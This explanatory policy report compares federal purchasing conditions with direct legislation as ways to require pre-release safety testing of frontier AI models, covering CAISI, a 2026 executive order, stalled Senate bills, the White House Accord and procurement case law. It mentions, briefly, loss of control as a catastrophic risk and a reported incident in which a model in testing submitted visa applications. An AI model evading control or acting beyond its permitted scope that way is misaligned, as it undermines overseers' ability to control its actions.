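# Purchasing conditions versus direct regulation as a route to frontier AI safety

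## What is the difference between regulating AI developers by contract and by law?

A government can influence what a company does as a lawmaker or as a customer. Direct regulation places a legal duty on every company that meets a definition, whether or not the company sells to the government. Purchasing conditions are terms a company must meet to win a government contract, keep it or get paid under it. Both can require the same behaviour, such as testing an AI model for dangerous abilities before release, and still differ in which companies they reach and what happens when a company refuses.

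The difference now matters in the United States because Congress has passed no law requiring such tests. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* at the end of September that negotiations had stalled. Meanwhile, federal agencies keep buying AI. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by Congress's auditor, GAO, notes that agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. Some advocates want the government to use its purchases to obtain safety measures that no federal statute yet requires.

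### Developers, severe risks and the government's testers

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. A law needs a more precise definition, and legislators have mostly used thresholds for computing power and money. California's frontier AI law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), reproduced in the online policy archive AGORA, covers developers of models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a top tier for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A contract does not need such a definition, because it binds whoever signs it.

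The severe risks at issue are mass harms, not biased or mistaken answers. The California law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Without meaningful human oversight, it might carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user, which is known as loss of control. Cyberattacks became prominent in the debate in spring 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos model, which the Miami Herald reported could make complex attacks easier and quicker to carry out.

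The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, is the civilian office that tests for such abilities. CAISI and its predecessor have had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what the models can do without full safeguards.

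President Trump added a second channel in June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, while the public has no definition of a covered frontier model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished the detailed testing framework in August but did not publish it, and Conner's *The Many Open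 Questions* (2026) found it still unpublished in mid-October.

All of these arrangements are voluntary. The president's order expressly bars reading its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing. The White House Accord that six companies signed on September 29 is also a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that in December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. Purchasing conditions and direct regulation are two ways to add some compulsion to arrangements like these.

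### How a federal purchase works

Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI system to summarise claim files. Its staff first define what they need, plan the purchase and issue a solicitation, which invites companies to make offers. They then evaluate the offers, negotiate and choose a winner. After the award, they monitor the company's performance and administer the contract until they close it out. GAO calls these the pre-award, award and post-award phases. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for all three phases.

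Agencies must judge offers solely on the criteria stated in the solicitation, as the law professor David Rubenstein points out in The Regulatory Review's *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI*. An agency that left dangerous-capability testing out of its solicitation therefore cannot reward a bidder for it afterwards. Separately, the contracting officer decides before award whether the company itself is fit to do the government's business, a check called the responsibility determination. Rubenstein suggests using that check for AI as well, for instance by requiring vendors to let independent auditors examine their systems.

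A signed contract binds the parties through its clauses. The Department of Energy already has a clause for AI, though it covers political neutrality in model outputs, not catastrophic risk. Tillipman (2026) describes how it works in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*. The department treats compliance as "material" to a company's eligibility for award and payment, and may terminate the contract if the company fails to comply. The clause is also a flow-down, meaning that the main contractor must pass it on to its subcontractors, in this case at every tier. This matters for frontier AI because agencies often get a model as part of another product, such as a cloud platform or a contractor's software. A developer that never signs a federal contract may still face federal terms through the company that does.

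Many agencies order from the Federal Supply Schedules, which are catalogues of goods and services from vendors that the General Services Administration (GSA) has approved in advance. In 2025 the White House told agencies to consolidate purchasing in GSA and to favour commercial products, so a term in GSA's contracts could apply to many orders at once. Some agencies can also work outside the FAR by using an other transaction agreement, whose terms are whatever the parties negotiate.

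### Floors, points and reach

An agency can make a safety condition an eligibility floor, which excludes any bidder that fails to meet it, however good or cheap its product. It can instead make the condition an evaluation factor, giving a better rating to bidders that meet it while letting others still win on price or quality. Tillipman argues that the evaluation factor is often more powerful at first, because companies change their behaviour to gain the advantage before anyone announces a mandate, and that an agency can later turn the factor into a floor.

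That seems right where several suppliers are close rivals. It is less convincing where one model is clearly the best for the job, since losing a few points will not change the result, or where every bidder has the same credential, since the factor then does not distinguish between them.

Conditions also differ in reach. A product-level condition covers only the model or service that the government buys, while a supplier-wide condition covers everything the seller does, including models the government never buys. If a developer sells an agency last year's model while preparing a much more capable one for the public, a product-level testing condition would require it to test only the old model, while a supplier-wide condition would cover both. A condition's reach doesn't determine its strictness. An agency could set a minimum requirement for the product, or give points for good conduct across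 the supplier's whole business.

The clearest proposal for a supplier-wide rule comes from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). In a May letter to President Trump, its president, Brad Carson, recommended selecting developers for review rather than individual models. He argued that a threshold based on the model alone would soon be out of date, because a system's abilities now depend on the base model, the software around it and the computing power behind it. His test would cover developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year or earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

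### One testing duty, written four ways

Under this duty, government testers should examine a model before its developer releases it, checking whether it can carry out cyberattacks or help make weapons. The wording below for the clause and the evaluation factor is illustrative. The eligibility rule follows Carson's letter, and the statute is a real bill.

A contract could require testing with a clause such as "the contractor shall deliver no model under this contract until CAISI has tested it for cyberattack and weapons capability." This product-level condition takes effect only when a developer signs the contract, and it covers only the models delivered under that contract, so the developer could sell the same model to the public before CAISI has tested it.

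As an evaluation factor, the sentence would appear in the solicitation as *the agency will give a higher technical rating to an offer whose model has completed a CAISI evaluation*. Developers would have no duty to complete the evaluation, and one that didn't want CAISI to evaluate its model could still bid and hope to win on other grounds.

A supplier-wide eligibility rule applies to the company rather than to the model it is offering. Carson proposed making federal contracts conditional on a completed pre-release evaluation and approval for release. The letter leaves open, among other things, whether a failed test on one model would bar the developer from selling its other models to the government. The Miami Herald described the proposal as a condition of the company's eligibility, and the table classifies it the same way.

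The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that has not become law, would require every covered developer to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. No one could deploy an advanced system commercially without complying. Deployment would include releasing an open-source model, which may involve no customer. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a computing-power threshold would determine which developers are covered.

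| Form of the duty | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | The company that signs, and its subcontractors if the clause flows down | Delivery of a model under the contract | CAISI tests; the contracting officer enforces | Loss of payment or of the contract |
| Evaluation factor | Nobody; bidders choose whether to seek the points | An offer in response to a solicitation | The agency's evaluators, using CAISI's results | A lower rating and perhaps a lost award |
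| Supplier-wide eligibility rule | Large frontier developers that want federal contracts | Release of any frontier model, to any customer | CAISI | No federal contracts, though the release stays lawful |
| Statute (Senate bill 2938) | Every covered developer | Commercial deployment, including open-source release | Department of Energy | Deployment is illegal; fines of at least $1 million a day |

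Only a statute makes it unlawful to release a noncompliant model. A developer that breaks a buyer's eligibility rule loses that customer, possibly a very large one, but can still sell to everyone else.

A statute can be less strict than a contract. The Senate bill would require developers to take part in testing but sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could deploy its model even if the model did badly. Carson's rule requires approval. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found another proposed framework similarly lenient, because evaluation by CAISI would be mandatory but CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. How much a rule demands is a separate choice from whom it binds, and people comparing contracts and statutes can easily confuse the two.

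All four versions also depend on competent testers, who are scarce. Tillipman notes that agency purchasing teams generally lack the expertise, test environments and classified threat information to judge a frontier model's cyber abilities themselves. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support AI evaluation for USAi, the GSA platform on which agencies try out and adopt AI. Regulation by statute would still require a testing office like CAISI, but a statute could give that office money and legal standing, which a contract clause cannot.

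### Substitute, bridge or supplement

The boldest claim for purchasing conditions is that they make a law unnecessary, because the government can get what it needs from frontier developers by contract. Tillipman describes something close to this. In her account, the government's buying power can turn a voluntary testing framework into a requirement for doing federal business, without any statute or regulation that mentions a licence. She does not recommend this, and has criticised vendor-by-vendor contracting as inadequate public governance. For the claim to hold, purchasing conditions would have to cover roughly the same developers and risks as a good statute, and continue to cover them even when a developer would rather give up the sale.

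The more modest claim is that conditions can be a useful bridge until a law passes. Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, offered contract conditions as a first step that the administration could enforce immediately. In the same letter, he urged it to work with Congress to write the regime into statute, because the next administration could easily reverse an executive order. The conditions can be narrower than the eventual law, but they have to lead to it. There is some precedent in the federal security programme for cloud services, which began as White House budget office guidance before Congress put it into statute. However, in discussing why companies welcomed the June order, Tillipman argues that agreeing to a voluntary regime is the best argument against a mandatory one. Contract terms that look good enough could likewise reduce the pressure on Congress to legislate.

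The supplement claim is that purchasing conditions belong alongside a law permanently, because the government has its own reasons to care about what it buys. Rubenstein takes this view of AI procurement in general in The Regulatory Review, arguing that procurement law cannot solve every problem but that reform that leaves it out will be dangerously incomplete. This is the easiest of the claims to defend, since the conditions need only add something to what a statute does, but it is also the least helpful to anyone hoping to manage without a statute. If contracts turn out to miss a developer that sells nothing to the US government, that would seriously weaken the substitute claim but not the supplement claim.

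## Why do advocates think purchasing conditions can come sooner than a statute?

A federal statute has to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, before the president can sign it. A purchasing condition needs only the executive branch, which already writes solicitations, rates offers and drafts contracts. Advocates can add that CAISI already tests frontier models, so a contract could refer to those tests. The main developers also already supply the government and want more of its business. Tillipman observes that contractors rarely walk away from the government, though they do fight over the terms.

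### Carson's letter to the president

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to President Trump on May 11, 2026, after reports that the administration planned to screen frontier models before release. He suggested three measures to make such a review "immediately enforceable". NIST and CAISI would develop evaluation methods, benchmarks and disclosure formats. Agencies would make federal contracts conditional on a completed evaluation and approval for release. Developers would also have to report under Title VII of the Defense Production Act on cyber risks and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. That Cold War law lets the president collect information from companies for national defence.

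Even Carson's first step did not rely on contracts alone. That reporting duty is not a purchasing condition, because the Defense Production Act also applies to companies that sell the government nothing. A developer that gave up its federal contracts would escape the testing condition but would still have to report.

He also tried to close some loopholes. His spending and revenue thresholds would count affiliated companies together, so a developer could not restructure to stay below them. He wanted developers to report security incidents whether or not they had released the model involved, and cited the unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos as a case that a check before release would not have caught. To guard against political abuse, he recommended a public catalogue of evaluation methods and findings, GAO audits, and recusal of reviewers whose agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute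 with the developer.

Agencies could write the contract condition into solicitations quickly, but it would rest on evaluation methods that NIST and CAISI had yet to develop, so "immediately enforceable" overstates it. CAISI's earlier evaluations gave it a real head start on measuring what a model can do, but someone would still have to decide which results are good enough for a developer to release the model.

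### The argument from cybersecurity

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had made a more general case for purchasing rules during the Biden administration, in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*. It used cybersecurity as its model. The US government wrote a framework for managing cyber risks and used procurement rules to enforce such standards among its suppliers. CSET argued that governments and industries around the world also adopted the framework because so many top companies count the US government as a major customer. It thought AI was at a similar point, with risk frameworks under development, legislation to promote them and calls to write them into procurement rules.

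The analogy gives some support to the case for speed, because agencies would be using a method they know. But CSET also listed the difficulties agencies had with it, such as matching a rule's burden to the risk and deciding when to trust a supplier's word or verify it. Its recommendations would take time to carry out. The government would first sort AI systems into risk categories and reserve costly audits for the riskier ones. It would train its purchasing staff and set up a centre of excellence for AI standards. Outside auditors could make up for the shortage of federal experts, though CSET wanted the government to keep the final decision.

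A cybersecurity rule mostly requires a company to follow known good practice, which an auditor can check against a list. Dangerous-capability tests measure what a new frontier model can do, so testers may have to design part of the test for each generation of models. CSET wrote its blueprint for AI suppliers in general, so it fits a duty to keep a safety plan or report incidents better than it fits pre-release evaluation.

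### The stalled bills

The strongest part of the argument is Congress's record in 2026. Members wrote several frontier AI bills over the summer. A House proposal from June would have given CAISI a basis in statute and required audits. The industry group NetChoice supported the effort in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the news syndicator ArcaMax. The FRONTIER Act, which sets tiers of developers, followed in the House in July. The same month, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. A developer that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

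A law was most likely to come from talks among three senators: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the next week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a "rocky road ahead" because the negotiators disagreed about how far to go.

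*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that the draft bill would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. They had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that any deal require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

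By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026), for *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said that any markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the lame duck, the period between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. He had already cancelled one markup before the August recess. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Everett and Gold that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame duck too, except for his own narrower proposal for a "kill switch" that companies would control.

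Also on September 29, Warner tried to bypass the committee by asking the Senate to pass a new bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, explains that this procedure fails if a single senator objects, and Cruz did. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and put safety plans in place. They would report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

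Cruz said he shared the concern about safety but thought the bill would give too much authority to the board and the department. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal standard that dealt with the growing patchwork of state laws. One senator's objection was enough to stop Warner's bill, so Cruz's doesn't prove that most senators opposed it. The disagreement also didn't follow party lines exactly. In a Washington Post article the same day, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for mandatory testing before release. The failed talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar are better evidence of how slow a statute can be, because those three senators were trying to write one together.

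House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters after a White House lunch with technology executives that Congress would keep deliberating, and he did not commit to any bill. By early December, a month after the midterms, Congress had still passed no law requiring frontier developers to test their models. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January will have to be reintroduced.

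Purchasing conditions avoid two of the disputes that held up these bills. A contract term leaves state law in place, so nobody has to agree on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. It also leaves the developer free to release a model to other customers, so nobody has to decide how much power the government should have to block a release. Some senators wanted that power, however, and a contract cannot supply it. Someone must also still decide who runs the tests, as the White House's experience in June shows.

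### What the June order does

Trump's executive order on advanced AI and security took weeks where the Senate bills took months, but it also met resistance. Tillipman recounts that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar. Trump signed a changed version twelve days later, on June 2. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the government's period of access to new models was 90 days in an earlier outline and 30 in the final order. Opponents can therefore delay and weaken executive action without a vote in Congress.

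The testing scheme has two parts. In the first, officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop the classified benchmark of cyber abilities that the NSA director uses to decide which frontier models are covered. NIST has only a consulting role.

The second part is the voluntary framework, under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can work with the government to choose the "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The government itself can get the model up to 30 days before those partners do, and the public release may come later still. In the Federation of American Scientists critique, Mingyan Liu pointed out that the order sets no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. She proposed that NIST publish some, and that independent,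 government-funded research centres assess the models before federal agencies make the final decision.

The disclaimer in the White House order covers only the testing section, so it is narrower than Defense One's description of the order as forbidding agencies to impose licensing requirements. It leaves open what agencies may demand as buyers under their ordinary procurement powers, within whatever legal limits apply. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), published by the law firm, similarly describes the order as voluntary in form but as building "significant institutional architecture".

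Carson sent his letter three weeks before the order was signed, and the order falls well short of what he asked for. It contains no contract condition and no equivalent of his green light. It covers cyber abilities but not the biological, chemical and nuclear weapons he wanted to add, and it gives the main decision to the NSA, though he wanted CAISI to have at least an advisory role. Tillipman calls the covered designation a classified risk label because it marks a model as powerful enough to need special handling but does not certify it as safe. An agency that tied its contracts to this framework could reward developers for taking part, but it could not require them to meet a safety standard, because the framework does not set one.

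### Three routes from a voluntary scheme to a condition of sale

Tillipman describes three ways the government could make this voluntary framework a practical requirement for its suppliers. Congress could write a purchasing rule, the White House could write one through the procurement system, or individual agencies could simply ask for participation when they buy.

Her model for action by Congress is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products complied, other large buyers began to ask for the same documents, and many vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than two versions. In July, Senator Warner's office (2026) announced a similar bill for AI, which would bar agencies from buying systems capable of generating child sexual abuse material or non-consensual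 intimate images. Such a rule may be easier to pass than a duty on the whole industry, but it is still an act of Congress, so it gives little support to the argument that contracts are faster.

The executive branch can do more to introduce purchasing conditions than to pass a statute. The president issues an order, and the White House budget office, OMB, turns it into instructions for agencies. Officials can then amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which is slow, or, more quickly, authorise deviations from it for whole classes of contracts and issue interim guidance. Both can take effect before the FAR is amended. The Energy Department's clause on political neutrality in AI outputs followed from a presidential order and the OMB memo implementing it.

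A second example is the national security memorandum Trump issued within days of the June order. It directed defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. This includes contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. The memorandum suggests that the executive branch can tie its purchases to a company's general conduct, as a supplier-wide safety condition would have to do. Neither example shows that an administration would use the same method to require dangerous-capability tests, and the Trump administration had just cut back its own voluntary scheme after industry complaints.

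The informal route requires no statute, regulation or government-wide clause. An agency buying an advanced AI system could make participation in the testing framework an evaluation factor, or its contracting officer could weigh it in the responsibility determination. Main contractors would also have a reason to press their AI suppliers. If a supplier's failure makes a contractor's certification of compliance false, the contractor may be liable under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Tillipman expects contractors to protect themselves through agreements that require AI companies to do things such as report incidents and cooperate with audits.

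Setting conditions agency by agency is probably the fastest route, because one agency could start with its next solicitation. Tillipman thinks this approach would also be hard to oppose. The people who stopped the signing ceremony had a single target, whereas opponents of these conditions would face thousands of solicitations and contract clauses, with no obvious one to contest. But leaving the conditions to individual agencies would also make coverage uneven. If the Treasury asked for testing and the Interior Department did not, a developer could keep selling to Interior without it.

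Tillipman adds that agencies may come to favour tested models without any written preference. No official wants to be responsible for choosing a model that later causes a major cyber incident, and an official could cite a completed government evaluation to defend the choice. This depends on buyers knowing which models the government has evaluated. Tillipman notes a Wall Street Journal report that, a week after the order, administration officials told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while they implemented the order. CAISI could still share results with agencies privately, but other bidders and the public would find it hard to check how an agency had used them.

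### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) on September 29, the same day that Cruz blocked Warner's bill. The accord is neither a contract nor a law, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (listed under SpaceX in later reports). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among them. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members.

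The Accord had no dates at first. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took charge of following it up. In October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The directive followed an incident at Anthropic in which, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), a model in testing had submitted visa applications.

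The companies then agreed deadlines with the task force in early December. Stan reported that each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

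Speed alone would favor voluntary pledges such as the Accord over contracts. The Accord went from signature to agreed deadlines in about two months, and if the companies meet those deadlines, they will have auditors within about three months of signing. It also applies to each company as a whole, including its dealings with private customers, which a product-level purchasing condition would not. But a contract lets an agency withhold payment or choose another supplier when a company breaks its promise. The Accord gives the government no comparable remedy, although companies that hope for federal business may not want to antagonize the task force.

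An agency could turn one of the Accord's pledges into an evaluation factor, for example by asking bidders to show that an outside auditor had examined their safety controls. This would be a version of Tillipman's informal route, with the advantage that the largest developers have already agreed to hire such auditors.

### Who claims what

Carson treats purchasing conditions as a bridge to a statute. Besides contract conditions, he urged Trump to work with Congress to set up an enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties and refer deliberate violations for prosecution. A buyer has neither power, so his proposal eventually needs a statute. The stalled Senate talks are a reason to start with contract conditions, but they also make the enforcement office harder to create.

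CSET comes close to arguing that purchasing conditions should supplement legislation. It treats procurement as a way to enforce AI standards among the government's suppliers, and it discusses legislation on those standards as part of the same development. It does not argue that contracts make a general law unnecessary. Warner's proposals combine the two approaches more clearly. His July bill on abusive images includes a ban on federal purchases, a testing process and a right for victims to sue, and he has separately sought to impose duties directly on frontier developers.

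Tillipman comes closest to claiming that purchasing conditions can substitute for a statute, but she offers this as a forecast. She expects oversight of frontier models to arrive through contract terms even if Congress does nothing, and she worries about how much of it outsiders will be able to see. She would prefer a system in which CAISI publishes a common testing method and accredits outside assessors, and the NSA contributes classified information about threats. She says CAISI currently lacks the money and statutory backing for this, and that Congress should provide both.

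The people who sound most satisfied without a statute defend voluntary pledges rather than purchasing conditions. Basu reports that Sacks, now an adviser to Trump on AI, welcomed the Accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the Accord but called it only "a start". The Accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, as Roll Call reported, but sets no date.

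## What legal power does the government have to put safety conditions in contracts?

A purchasing condition is faster than a statute only if it survives in court. Contractors and states have sued over presidential purchasing rules for decades, and presidents have lost several of those cases since 2021. The result often depends on how closely the rule relates to what the government is buying, which makes a condition covering a developer's whole business harder to defend.

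### The procurement statute

A president who wants a condition in all federal contracts usually relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act. Congress passed it to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying goods and services. The act lets the president issue policies he "considers necessary" to carry it out, as long as they are consistent with it. Presidents have used this power more and more. *Improving Economy and Efficiency in Federal Contracting* (2022), from George Mason University, counted 35 executive orders that relied on the act between 1993 and March 2022.

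Courts ask whether a condition has a close enough link, or "nexus", to economy and efficiency in federal buying, but they disagree about how close the link must be. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities Under DEI Executive Order* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court has never decided the question. The outcome can therefore depend on which regional appeals court, or circuit, hears the case.

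An agency can set safety conditions without a presidential order, but the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires it to let all qualified companies compete. It may include restrictive conditions in a solicitation only to the extent that it needs them, and a company that thinks the agency has gone further can protest in the Court of Federal Claims. An agency that wants a tested model therefore has to explain why its own work requires one.

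### Inflation and strikes

The link test comes from a dispute over inflation. In November 1978 President Carter announced voluntary wage and price standards for the whole economy and told agencies to make contractors certify that they complied if their contracts were worth more than $5 million. A company that broke the standards could lose its contract and be barred from future ones. Labour unions sued, and in June 1979 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the programme by six votes to three.

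In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979), Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright read "economy" and "efficiency" broadly, to cover the quality and suitability of what the government buys as well as its price. He found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the standards and those goals because the standards would probably hold down prices in negotiated contracts and, if they slowed inflation, reduce the government's costs generally. An agency might sometimes have to turn away the lowest bidder, but Wright accepted the president's judgment that the savings would exceed the extra cost. He also warned that the ruling was not a "blank check".

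*Kahn* is the best precedent for a supplier-wide AI condition because Carter's standards covered a company's wages and prices generally, not just its government work. Still, the benefit Wright identified was lower prices for the government. The main benefit of testing every frontier model would be preventing disasters, which is harder to describe as a saving on federal purchases.

The same court took a stricter view in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). President Clinton had barred agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced workers during a lawful strike. Federal labour law allows employers to do this, and the court held that the president could not use contracts to take the right away. It rejected the government's argument that it was acting only as a customer, because the order set a broad labour policy for a large share of American companies.

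The court decided *Reich* on the basis of a conflict with another federal statute, so it did not overrule *Kahn*. No federal statute gives developers a comparable right to release untested models, and *Reich* alone would probably not defeat a testing condition. But a developer could use the court's reasoning to argue that a condition on all of its models amounts to regulation.

### Vaccines and wages

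President Biden required employees working on federal contracts to be vaccinated against Covid. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against him. According to Arnold & Porter, the Fifth Circuit relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for measures of exceptional economic or political importance. In the Eleventh Circuit's case, *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), one judge concluded that Biden had probably exceeded his power under the Procurement Act. A second judge agreed with the result but did not join her opinion, and the third dissented.

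Biden also ordered contractors to pay their workers at least $15 an hour, but the Ninth Circuit ruled against the government in *State v. Su* (2024). According to Arnold & Porter, the court held that a president can use the act only to carry out one of its operative provisions, and most of those concern the government's own contracting procedures rather than how contractors run their businesses. The Tenth Circuit instead followed the D.C. Circuit's broader approach. The government later revoked both of Biden's orders, so the Supreme Court had no reason to settle the disagreement.

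A rule that an agency's AI model must pass a cyberattack test seems easier to defend than either order, because it is about the product, while both orders were about a contractor's workforce. Even under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the government could cite an operative provision that lets agencies state their needs and restrict solicitations accordingly.

### The 2026 ruling on construction contracts

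On April 21, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit considered the statute in a case about another Biden order, which President Trump had kept. The order generally requires contractors on federal construction projects worth $35 million or more to sign a project labor agreement, which sets employment terms with unions before work starts. Two builders' associations asked for an injunction, but Chief Judge William Pryor (2026), writing for the court in *Associated Builders and Contractors Florida First Coast Chapter v. General Services Administration*, concluded that they were unlikely to win their case.

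Pryor held that the lead opinion in the vaccine case did not bind the court, because only one judge had adopted its reading of the act. He then gave presidents considerable room. On his reading, a president can tell agencies which restrictive conditions to put in their solicitations, even if Congress has never mentioned those conditions. He rejected the major questions argument because the president was acting as a buyer, a role in which courts give the government more freedom than when it regulates the public. (States have a similar freedom when they choose what to buy.)

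Judge Nancy Abudu agreed with the result but not with all of Pryor's reasons. Pryor had borrowed language about deference to the president from Supreme Court cases on immigration and tariffs. Abudu objected that those cases involved national security, immigration and foreign affairs, while the Procurement Act deals only with the president as a proprietor. Her objection matters for AI because an administration defending a testing rule would surely cite the dangers of weapons and cyberattacks. On her view, courts should not give a purchasing rule the extra deference they give national security decisions just because it addresses those dangers.

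The ruling helps supporters of purchasing conditions, but it has limits. The builders brought a facial challenge, meaning they attacked the order as written rather than its use in a particular contract. To win on the statutes, they had to show that no application of the order could be lawful. That was nearly impossible because the order allowed exceptions, including when an agreement would not make purchasing more efficient or would drive away too many bidders. The trial judge had found that agencies consistently declined to use the exceptions, but Pryor thought this irrelevant to a facial challenge. A bidder that lost a specific contract could still raise that point.

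Officials writing an AI testing order could copy this design. They might let an agency waive the test when CAISI cannot finish it in time, or when requiring it would leave only one bidder. Carter's programme also had waivers, including one for products essential to national security that the government could not feasibly get elsewhere. Waivers make an order easier to defend but also easier to avoid, and the agencies most eager to use a model are the most likely to want one.

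### Diversity certifications

Lawsuits over the Trump administration's use of contracts to act against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes are the most recent test of what the government can require contractors to certify. A January 2025 order required contractors to certify that they ran no DEI programmes that violated anti-discrimination law. In March 2025 a judge in Illinois temporarily stopped the Labor Department from demanding the certification. Fortune's *Federal judge halts parts of Trump’s anti-DEI executive orders* (2025) explained that companies feared the requirement because a false certification could bring crippling penalties under the False Claims Act.

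Other courts sided with the government. In *National Urban League v. Trump*, Judge Timothy Kelly (2025) refused to block the 2025 orders. In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit overturned a Maryland judge's injunction. According to JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against DEI Executive Orders*, the court reasoned that nobody has a constitutional right to run DEI programmes that break anti-discrimination law. The court added that organisations could still sue if the government terminated their contracts because of protected speech.

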